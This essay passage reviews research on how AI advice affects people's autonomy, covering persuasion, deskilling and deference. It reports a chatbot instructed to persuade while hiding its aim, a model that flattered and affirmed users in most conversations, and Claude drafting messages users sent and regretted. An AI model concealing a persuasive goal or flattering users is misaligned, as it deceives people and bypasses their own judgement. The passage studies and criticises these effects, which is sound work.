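The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which the disclosure revealed the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran it in July 2026, just before the EU began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They asked 1,500 UK adults for their views on one of 60 policy issues. Each person then had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a particular position. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

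The groups differed only in the disclosure they saw. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

Without any disclosure, people moved an average of 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, they moved about as far (13.1 points), but when they also saw the chatbot's instructions, they moved only 6.3 points. People who saw the instructions also argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and liked the chatbot less, although they were not significantly angrier.

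The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In all three groups, 98 or 99 per cent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. From the instructions, people learned which belief the chatbot was promoting, which was new to them and useful. They did not learn how a language model works or which features of their messages influenced its replies. This suggests that people who want to guard against a system's influence may need to know its aim more than what it is or how it works. The same was true of the kidney tool and its ranking by ten-year survival.

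This is only one possible reading of the result, because the disclosure revealed the chatbot's intent, its method and its instruction to hide that intent all at once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they cannot separate the effect of revealing the intent from the effects of revealing the other two. Most people would become suspicious on learning that a chatbot had been told to deceive them. They might be much less wary of a clinic's chatbot that openly said "I am here to explain the advantages of surgery."

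The warnings in the essay experiments also disclosed a bias, but had no effect. One difference is that the UK participants read the exact position the chatbot would defend, so they knew which claims to examine. They could also reply to the chatbot, whereas it is harder to argue with a suggestion in the middle of one's own sentence. These explanations are guesses, since the experiments also used different models, topics and measures.

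It is also uncertain whether the people whose opinions moved less were better off. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and some of its points may have been good. A person who dismisses a sound argument because a campaign paid for it avoids being influenced but may end up with a worse opinion. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, but to tell whether these people judged the arguments better, we would also need to know how far their opinions should have moved.

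The result also depends on honest disclosure by whoever runs the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. They add that people may pay less attention to disclosures as they get used to seeing them. Even in this experiment, where the disclosure was prominent and unusually frank, about half of the chatbot's effect remained.

### Advisers who admit their bias

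Researchers have spent much longer studying human advisers who disclose an interest or a bias, and the results give reasons for caution. One study is very close to the kidney case. Surgeons tend to recommend surgery, and some tell their patients so. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel analyzed recordings of consultations and ran a randomized laboratory experiment for *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (2016). They found that patients whose surgeons disclosed this bias trusted them more and were more likely to choose surgery.

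The recordings came from 219 men with prostate cancer at four hospitals for American veterans. University of Utah Health's *When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016) reports that 35 of the men heard their surgeon acknowledge the bias, and that 25 of these leaned towards surgery afterwards, compared with 47 of the 184 who did not hear this. The surgeons who mentioned their bias also recommended surgery more strongly, which could explain much of the difference. The laboratory experiment does not have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to hear the disclosure or not.

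Admitting bias can increase trust because it seems honest. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, tested a remedy and found that people discounted advice more when advisers also had to say that the law required them to disclose their conflict of interest. A hospital that voluntarily announces its chatbot's limitations might likewise gain trust by seeming honest, whatever the announcement says.

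Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people sometimes trusted advice less after learning about the adviser's interest but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would deny the adviser a benefit. The woman with the bad disc could have felt this pressure if her surgeon had mentioned earning more from operations. People may feel less of it from a chatbot, which has no income to lose, but they may still feel it from a doctor known to favour the chatbot's recommendation.

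Disclosure may also change how advisers behave. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people discounted biased advice too little even when they knew about the conflict of interest, and that advisers exaggerated more after disclosing it, partly because they felt that disclosure gave them moral permission to. If companies behave like these advisers, a duty to disclose a chatbot's commercial aims could encourage them to bias its advice more.

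Later work gives less cause for alarm about how disclosure affects people who receive advice. In 2019, Sunita Sah reported on a repeat of an experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). She found little or no effect on advice recipients, as the original study had. Disclosure did not make them less accurate, but it also did not make them discount the advice more.

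Some laboratory experiments find that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The UK chatbot experiment is open to the same criticism, because its disclosure quoted an instruction to conceal the chatbot's goal. A disclosure about a surgeon who sincerely overrates surgery, or about a tool trained on such surgeons' records, would be much less dramatic because there would be no deliberate lie to reveal.

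### Nudges that people know about

An influence can also persist without an adviser or an argument. A nudge steers people by the way it presents their options, for example by making one the default, which takes effect unless they choose another. Critics often object that nudges work only because people are unaware of them. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015) with hypothetical advance directives, the forms on which people say what treatment they would want if they were dying and could no longer speak for themselves.

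Participants stated an overall goal and then answered questions about five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Some forms had the answers that would prolong life already ticked, and others had the answers that would avoid discomfort ticked. Among people who did not know about the defaults, 46.9 per cent of treatment answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2 per cent when prolonging life was, so the default made a difference of about 17 percentage points. Among those who learned about the defaults before filling in the form, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 per cent, which reduced the difference to about 10 points.

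The people who had not known about the defaults then learned about them and filled in a new form with nothing ticked. Their answers still differed by 11 points depending on the first form's default. The effort of changing a tick could not explain this difference, because they had to answer every question again. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the first form may have led them to think about the treatments differently.

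The defaults did not affect people's overall goal. More than three-quarters of participants in every group preferred comfort to a longer life. This may be because they already had a firm view about their goal, whereas few people have thought about whether they would want dialysis. If so, a settled opinion may protect a person better than a warning. However, the participants were highly educated, and a study of seriously ill patients completing real directives found that defaults did affect their overall goals.

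The researchers welcomed their findings because the results suggest that a hospital could openly use a helpful default and still benefit patients. One of them, David Hagmann, adds in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that the default must be the best one for the individual. But a default that is best for most patients may be wrong for the woman with the tumour, and knowing about it would only partly protect her.

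### Feeling that a decision is one's own

Explanations may also affect whether people feel a decision is theirs. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2026), Margondai, Willox and colleagues report an experiment in which 557 students, most of them studying business, imagined making decisions on matters such as hiring, budgets and suppliers. Everyone received the same AI recommendations. Half saw only a brief statement, and the other half also saw six to eight points explaining the AI's reasoning. After each decision, all the students rated statements such as "I would have control over the final outcome" on a five-point scale.

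Students who saw the detailed reasons gave an average rating of 3.73, compared with 3.84 for those who did not, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. Students rated ten scenarios, but the paper gives separate results for only six, and in four of these the difference was not significant. The two groups gave almost identical answers when asked at the end about autonomy in working with AI. The decisions were also hypothetical, and a manager who has to work with the person she hires might feel differently about who made the decision.

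Margondai and colleagues present the result as a reason to doubt general requirements for transparency. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't justify that doubt, because feeling autonomous is different from being autonomous. A student who reads eight good points that had not occurred to her may correctly realize that most of the reasoning came from the AI. If she had seen only the recommendation, she might have accepted it just as readily but felt more in charge.

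The essay experiments are a clearer example of the difference. Most participants felt that their opinions were their own while the AI was moving those opinions towards a position the researchers had chosen. A hospital that asked patients whether they had felt in control would miss this kind of influence. Conversely, a patient may feel that a frightening diagnosis has left her no choice, yet still weigh her options carefully and decide by her own values.

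Feeling autonomous cannot show whether a person was free from controlling influence. It still matters, because people who do not feel that a decision is theirs may take less responsibility for it or find their work less satisfying.

### When continued influence is harmless

Not every influence that survives disclosure threatens autonomy. Suppose the woman's surgeon admits to favouring surgery and then shows her a good study in which patients like her did better with an operation. The study changes her mind even though she knows about the bias. She has no reason to resist, because the surgeon's admission does not make the study any weaker. A person who ignored all advice from biased sources would be harder to influence but no better at governing her life.

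AI advice also does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues gave people a decision with real consequences. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some talked to ChatGPT-5.5 first, some talked to another participant, and some decided without advice. The study had 572 participants, including those who served as advisers.

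People rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But on average they donated £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence that the advice had no effect was only weak to moderate, so the study may have missed a small effect.

In this experiment, unlike the others, nobody had told the AI to persuade anyone. When it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 attempts. It seems to have adapted to the people it was talking to. It affirmed what they were doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers.

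The result therefore shows that a trusted and fluent AI does not always change people's decisions. It is less reassuring about AI designed to persuade. It also leaves open whether constant agreement affects people in ways that average donations don't show, for instance by making them surer of a choice they would otherwise have questioned. Maier and colleagues found that people considered an adviser less manipulative the more it agreed with them, so they would probably not notice such an effect.

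### Persuasion by reasons

If an influence can still work after it is disclosed and be harmless, we need another way to tell persuasion from manipulation. Concealment often makes an influence worse, but it doesn't determine whether the influence works through reasons. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who cite the philosopher Robert Noggle among others, object to covert influence because it conceals its purpose. But a friend who shows you accurate figures about lung cancer might hide his hope that you will give up smoking, and you could still change your mind for good reasons. The defaults on the advance directives also kept affecting people who knew exactly what they were for.

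A better criterion is whether the change in a person's mind depends on considerations relevant to the decision. If it does, the change should shrink or disappear when she learns that those considerations are false or do not apply to her. An influence bypasses her reasons to the extent that it would have changed her mind without them.

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that tumours like hers seldom spread within five years, and she chooses monitoring. She then learns that the figure is for a different kind of tumour. If she reconsiders, the chatbot had persuaded her with a reason, though a mistaken one. If she still prefers monitoring but cannot say why, something else about the conversation may be influencing her. She may have found other good reasons in the meantime, so one such test is not conclusive. The test does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it also applies to a tool that shifts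 people's priorities by accident. It has to be combined with a requirement of honesty, because a liar can also persuade people with what looks like a reason.

The defaults on the advance directives fail the test most clearly. Participants knew that the researchers had chosen the ticked answers at random and that other people's forms had the opposite answers ticked. A randomly placed tick is no reason to want or refuse dialysis, but it changed their answers. The only defence of the defaults is that they may have prompted some people to think of good reasons for the ticked answer, but even then, which reasons they thought of depended on chance.

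The advice about the trolley also does badly, because it influenced participants just as much without its argument. Advice can arguably be a reason in itself, as when a patient relies on a specialist with an excellent record. But the participants had no such record for ChatGPT, and they rated its moral authority at only 2.28 out of 6 on average. By their own assessment, its opinion should not have influenced them much.

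The writing suggestions are a mixed case. In the experiment on standardized testing, Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed another group the AI's arguments as a plain list before they wrote. Dolan reports that the list had a weaker effect than the suggestions. The arguments may account for part of the shift, but writing alongside the AI had a further effect. Perhaps people read the suggestions more closely than the list, in which case this further effect could also have come through reasons.

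A flattering chatbot's agreement fails as evidence for a different reason. The chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment would have sided with the user whatever had happened, so its agreement gave no information about who was right. The warning told users almost exactly this, so those who read it should have given the agreement no weight. The tailored advice about stocks is similar, because the AI could have argued for any of the six rankings. Tailoring can help people see how evidence relates to their own values, but here it made them more likely to accept a ranking that the researchers had assigned without considering those values.

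The UK chatbot is the hardest to classify. It used facts and evidence, so some of the 6.3 points that remained after full disclosure may have been reasonable persuasion. The half of the effect that disappeared may have come from misplaced trust, or people may have overreacted to the disclosure and dismissed good points. To find out, researchers could correct only the chatbot's false claims after the conversation. If people had been weighing its reasons, those who had relied on the false claims should move back towards their earlier opinions, and the others should mostly keep their new ones.

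## When relying on an AI is still one's own decision

A person can accept a chatbot's conclusion because she has judged its argument herself, or she can defer to the chatbot and accept the conclusion because the chatbot gave it. People regularly defer to doctors, plumbers and weather forecasters, and we don't usually think this means they have stopped running their own lives.

An AI empowers a person if it helps her act on her own values, for instance by giving her information or time that she would otherwise lack. It replaces her judgement if she would have done whatever it recommended, even something clearly bad by her own standards. This can happen even when she has the last word. A loan officer who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and probably just clicks "approve". Automation, meanwhile, can empower people. A man might compare several pension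 plans, choose a cautious one and let software trade for him for thirty years. The software is carrying out his decision, even though he never approves a trade.

### Deferring for one's own reasons

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz set out an influential account of when a person should let someone else's judgement replace her own. He argues that deferring is normally justified if she is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following an authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz was mainly interested in governments, but the account also fits expert advice.

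When this condition holds, Raz thinks a person should let the authority's verdict replace her own assessment, instead of treating it as one more consideration. The surgeon's tool correctly predicts tumour growth for 80 patients in 100, and she might be right about 65 on her own. If she overrules the tool whenever she disagrees with it, she will be right about 65, as if she had no tool. If she overrules it in a random half of those cases, she will be right about 72 or 73 on average. She does better by always following it, unless she can tell which of its predictions are wrong.

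Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A program might choose better spouses than most people choose for themselves, but many people would still want to choose their own. The exception includes no test for identifying these matters, and people reasonably disagree about which they are.

Under Raz's condition, the woman with the kidney tumour has good reason to defer to a tool with a good record about how the tumour will grow, because it can probably predict this better than she can. But a ranking by ten-year survival leaves out her husband and her dread of a long recovery, so she might act on her reasons as a whole less well if she followed it.

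The condition can also be met by luck. If she trusts a tool because its website looks professional, and the tool happens to be excellent, deferring to it serves her reasons well, but not because of her own competence. To defer autonomously, she also needs some evidence that the tool is reliable for patients like her.

Even a good authority makes mistakes, and Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. The total of a long addition can be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo the sum. But if all the numbers are whole and the total contains a fraction, the mistake is clear, even if it is tiny. Raz points out that a person can recognize clear mistakes without redoing the calculation, so she could reject those and still defer about everything else. This is harder with AI, because its mistakes are often great without being clear.

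### Autonomy that depends on other people

Some philosophers think that accounts of autonomy put too much weight on self-sufficiency. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several versions of this view in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). People learn from others how to reason, what to care about and when to trust themselves, and they still need others in order to use these abilities. On stronger versions of the view, certain relationships are part of what autonomy is, so a person completely dominated by someone else lacks autonomy even if she is content.

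The woman with the tumour might work out what she wants by talking to her husband, or to a friend who asks which outcome she would regret more. The decision is still hers even though she needed their help. So depending on an AI is not a problem in itself, and we have to ask how it affects her over time.

Buijsman and colleagues contrast therapists with chatbots in mental health care. A patient may depend heavily on a therapist, but the therapist has a duty to help the patient recover their autonomy. A chatbot offers constant company without that kind of relationship. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that they could no longer go for a walk without it.

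### Autonomy within a domain

Most earlier work on how AI affects its users considers their autonomy across life as a whole. Buijsman and colleagues focus on autonomy within a domain, such as diagnosis or investment. A person can lose autonomy in one domain and keep it everywhere else, and the loss may be worthwhile. A programmer who forgets how to write some code unaided but produces better software with an assistant may have more control over the things she wants to achieve. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing the ability to judge decisions or to control their own values. They discuss three causes: missing failure signals, loss of skill and unnoticed shifts in values.

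Unlike a damaged shovel, most AI systems give users no sign that something is wrong. Buijsman and colleagues doubt that confidence scores can solve this problem, because tiny changes to an input can make some systems give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence.

People who rely on AI for a task may become worse at it and may also lose confidence that they can do it unaided. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to work without the system. Auditors who had mostly used audit software were less able to perform audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. The loss of skill and the loss of confidence can reinforce each other, since someone who suspects that the AI is wrong but no longer trusts herself is unlikely to overrule it.

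AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. Students who reviewed each other's work gave specific and relevant suggestions while an AI prompted them, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the prompts stopped. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that this may not count as deskilling, because the study did not cover long-term effects.

The evidence about values is more indirect. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a biased assistant, much as in Williams-Ceci's essay experiments. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30 per cent noticed when it contradicted their opinion. Buijsman and colleagues infer that repeated use could gradually change people's values without their noticing.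 They consider this the hardest kind of damage to repair, because people can relearn a skill but may not realize that their values have changed. The experiments measured errors and opinions soon after a single session, so the claim about values over many years is a prediction.

Buijsman and colleagues propose remedies for each problem. A system could warn users when a case is unlike its training data. Institutions could also give people a task of their own, because it is hard to stay attentive when correcting an AI's work. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23 per cent when a language model wrote the first draft. By contrast, a Swedish breast-screening study replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI that read the images independently, and a patient had further tests if either the radiologist or the AI suspected cancer. Screening this way detected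 more cancers with less work, and the radiologist still examined every image.

Where people and AI must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI, much as pilots must keep up their skills. To protect values, they suggest systems that adapt to each user's values, and "positive friction", deliberate interruptions that prompt users to reflect. They concede that researchers have not yet shown that the warnings and the friction work. A system that adapts to a user's values may also end up agreeing with whatever she says.

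### Four questions about handing over a decision

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about a particular case:

1. Does the AI pursue a goal that the person chose, or at least knows and accepts?
2. Can the person tell when it fails?
3. Can the person take the decision back?
4. Does the person keep enough skill to do so?

The question about the goal comes from Raz's requirement that an authority serve a person's own reasons. If a tool pursues the wrong goal, making it more accurate only takes the user further from what she wants. The question about failure combines Raz's point about clear mistakes with Buijsman and colleagues' point about missing signals. The last two questions are about whether she is still in charge after handing over the decision, since a formal right to take it back does little for her if she no longer knows how to use that right.

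A decision can be a person's own even if she cannot notice mistakes or intervene after handing it over. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot notice a surgeon's mistake or stop the operation, but she can have chosen it autonomously by settling the important matters beforehand. In general, the less a person can correct later, the more she needs to know before she hands over the decision.

| Case | Whose goal? | Can the person notice a failure? | Can the person take it back? | What skill does that take? |
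|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation app | The driver's, if she wants the fastest route | Often | At almost any junction | Finding the way without the app |
| Automated investment plan | The saver's, if the provider has no hidden interest | By comparing it with similar plans | Usually, at some cost | Knowing how much loss she can bear |
| Surgery recommendation | Partly the patient's | Rarely, without a warning | Until the operation | Knowing and stating her priorities |
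| Advice on how to vote | Depends on how the chatbot compares parties | Rarely | Until she casts her vote | Judging parties and candidates |
| Prediction for an incapacitated patient | The patient's, if she authorized it earlier | No, but her representative might | No, but her representative can | Her representative's knowledge of her |

A driver following a navigation app barely thinks about her route, but she chose the destination and can ignore the app whenever she likes. She may become worse at finding her way, which matters little unless she drives in places without a signal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation is not disempowered.

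The saver can't tell from her balance alone whether the investment plan has failed. If it loses 12 per cent in a year when a standard fund with the same mix of shares and bonds loses 11, the software is probably working as it should. If the standard fund gained 5 per cent that year, she should find out what happened. The question about taking decisions back is also more complicated here, because she might choose a plan with a waiting period, knowing she tends to sell in a panic. The waiting period would give her less control on any given day but more control over whether she can afford to retire.

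The woman with the tumour can't undo surgery, but if she chooses monitoring, she can usually switch to surgery later, although the tumour might spread first. So she needs to be surer about the recommendation before accepting surgery than before accepting monitoring. She could also tell her surgeon about her husband and ask the surgeon to decide with that in mind. She would then be handing over the decision autonomously, even if she understood too little about surgery to make an informed choice about it herself.

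Voting is a better candidate for Raz's exception. Elections are valuable partly because citizens judge for themselves who should govern them, even if a chatbot that compares party programmes with a voter's stated priorities might pick a party that suits her better than the one she would choose. Relying on a chatbot is also risky in practice, because a single error in it can decide an election if a million voters all follow it, whereas many of the mistakes they make separately cancel out. Voters have always taken cues from newspapers, unions and friends, so some deference is normal, but it is more dangerous when most of it goes to one source.

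The last case comes from Brian Earp and colleagues' *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). When a patient can no longer decide, relatives often have to guess what she would have wanted, and many find this distressing. Earlier writers proposed an algorithm that would infer her wishes from those of demographically similar people. Critics objected that this ignores her own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues suggest adapting a language model to material about her, such as her earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate and would reflect her own reasons more directly.

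Suppose the woman has complications after surgery and loses consciousness. A model correctly predicts that she would refuse long-term dialysis. The prediction is about her values, but she has not made a choice. If she had approved the model in advance and asked her husband to check its predictions, following its prediction would carry out her own decision. If she had never heard of the model, its prediction would only be evidence for others deciding on her behalf, though perhaps better evidence than her husband's guess. The quality of the prediction also depends on what the model learned from. If it learned from an advance directive with answers already ticked, it might repeat the hospital's default as if it were her opinion.

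### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

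Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and motivated when it is off.

Other explanations are possible, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the extra workload might explain the fall. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient was low and hardly changed. *Augmentation or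 erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

A Norwegian trial then tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3 per cent before the AI period to 27.2 per cent after it among experienced doctors, and from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent among less experienced doctors. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

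Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have suffered an effect that occurs while AI is part of the routine and fades once it is gone. But their trial could have missed a small loss of skill. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was removed, and the group had gained many months of practice by then. Even a temporary effect would be a problem for hospitals where the AI is sometimes unavailable.

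### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition from slow deliberation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add AI as a third system and use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting its answers with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with offloading, in which a person strategically uses a tool, such as a calculator, as part of her own reasoning.

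Their three main experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

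People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. Access also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

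In another experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of ChatGPT's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20 per cent. This suggests that surrender depends partly on motivation, but the feedback also showed participants that ChatGPT was unreliable, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

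Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone consulted ChatGPT and followed its wrong answer. Across their experiments, this happened in 73 per cent of the cases in which ChatGPT misled or could have misled someone. That figure probably overstates the problem. Some of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway, as people working alone often did. Others may have read ChatGPT's explanation carefully and missed the flaw. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments with seven puzzles cannot establish that.

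Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender can be reasonable when the AI is better than the person. The participants had little reason to expect sabotage, but checking was often easy. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Someone who doesn't spend a few seconds checking can't notice a clear mistake.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for similar patterns outside the laboratory by analyzing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less aligned with their values.

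Researchers usually can't tell a user's real values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude rate this potential in each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which was rated severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those about health and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

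In some cases, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and users apparently sent them word for word. Some regretted sending them and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent. The real figures are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice ruined a relationship.

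The figures for potential have the opposite weakness. A user who regularly asks "what should I do" about significant decisions can count as moderately at risk, even if she has good reason to want an answer. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not inherently disempowering, so we can't treat the 8 per cent as the share of people whose judgement Claude replaced. The ratings are also rough. In tests, more than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels. Sharma and colleagues also assessed each conversation separately, so they could not follow how anyone's reliance developed over time.

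Users' approval is a poor guide to whether a decision was their own. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received above-average ratings, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received below-average ratings and often included some expression of regret. People seem to notice that a message was not really theirs more easily than they notice that a belief is false.

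### When the AI is more accurate

If an AI is better than people at a task, insisting on one's own judgement can lead to avoidable deaths or financial losses. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had AI and in 39.5 per cent while they used it. That is 76 more patients per 1,000 examinations. A doctor who refused the help to preserve her independence would miss some of these polyps.

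This is a serious objection to any view on which autonomy requires people to judge everything for themselves, but Raz's account does not require that. On his account, greater accuracy is a reason to defer, especially about facts such as whether a scan shows a polyp. That reason is weaker for the experienced doctors in the same trial, who did not find significantly more polyps with AI.

An accurate prediction does less to settle a decision that also depends on values. Suppose the kidney tool correctly predicts that, of 100 women like the patient, 95 will survive ten years if they have surgery and 93 if they choose monitoring. About two more women in every 100 will then die within ten years with monitoring than with surgery, and the patient should know this before she chooses. But even a perfect forecast could not show that she is wrong to accept this risk so that she can look after her husband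 now.

Loss of skill also makes it harder to measure how much an AI helps. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3 per cent on days with AI and 22.4 per cent on days without it, so the AI appears beneficial only when compared with the later unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may overstate the value of AI if it makes doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. The evidence for this is weak, since the patients differed between the periods and the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent was not significant after adjustment.

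An AI could become so reliable that doctors who overruled it would usually be wrong. Each doctor's ability to catch its errors would then matter less, and regular testing on many patients would matter more. The question about its goal would remain.

The objection is therefore strongest against professionals who decide for others. The woman with the tumour may turn down the option with the best survival rate, and she will bear most of the consequences herself. But if a doctor switches off a tool that would have found a polyp because she prefers to trust her own eyes, the consequences fall on her patient.

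## Designs that support judgement instead of replacing it

When the woman with the kidney tumour asks whether to have surgery, an AI can give her an answer or help her work one out. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that designers often automate a decision when they only meant to support it. They rank designs by how much of the analysis and choosing the software does. The table applies this idea to her question, using the invented survival figures of 95 and 93 in 100, and starts with the design that leaves her least to do.

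| Design | What the woman would see |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | "Surgery." |
| Recommendation with reasons | "Surgery. The size of your tumour and your age counted most towards this." |
| Her own answer first | "Which option are you leaning towards, and why?" After she answers, she sees the recommendation and its reasons. |
| Evidence for and against each option | "Surgery: about 95 of 100 patients like you survive ten years, but you would need weeks to recover and would lose some kidney function. Monitoring: about 93 of 100 survive ten years, and you can usually have surgery later, but you would need a scan every six months and the tumour might spread first." |
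| Questions only | "Who would look after your husband while you recovered? How would you cope with waiting for each scan? Which outcome would you regret more?" |

With the first two designs, she starts from a conclusion and has to reason backwards to decide whether she agrees. Holmberg and colleagues point out that this is still partly true of the third, because she has to make sense of the AI's separate analysis after it is done. The fourth design lets her weigh the outcomes herself, but somebody has chosen which outcomes to list. If the developers left out recovery time, the list would favour surgery without making that obvious, just as a ranking by survival does. The questions leave her the most freedom but would not give her the survival figures, so a design that leaves more to the person does not always support her better.

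### Answering before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and makes people think at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, including checklists and a pause before a final diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, and its suggestions were correct for about three in four meals.

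Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. These three forcing functions worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
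| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 per cent, but when the AI was wrong, people with forcing functions still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing also barely changed accuracy over all the meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the figures imply that people with forcing functions did slightly worse when it was right, finding the ingredient roughly 67 per cent of the time instead of 72. They seem to have become more sceptical of all the advice and only modestly better at telling good advice from bad.

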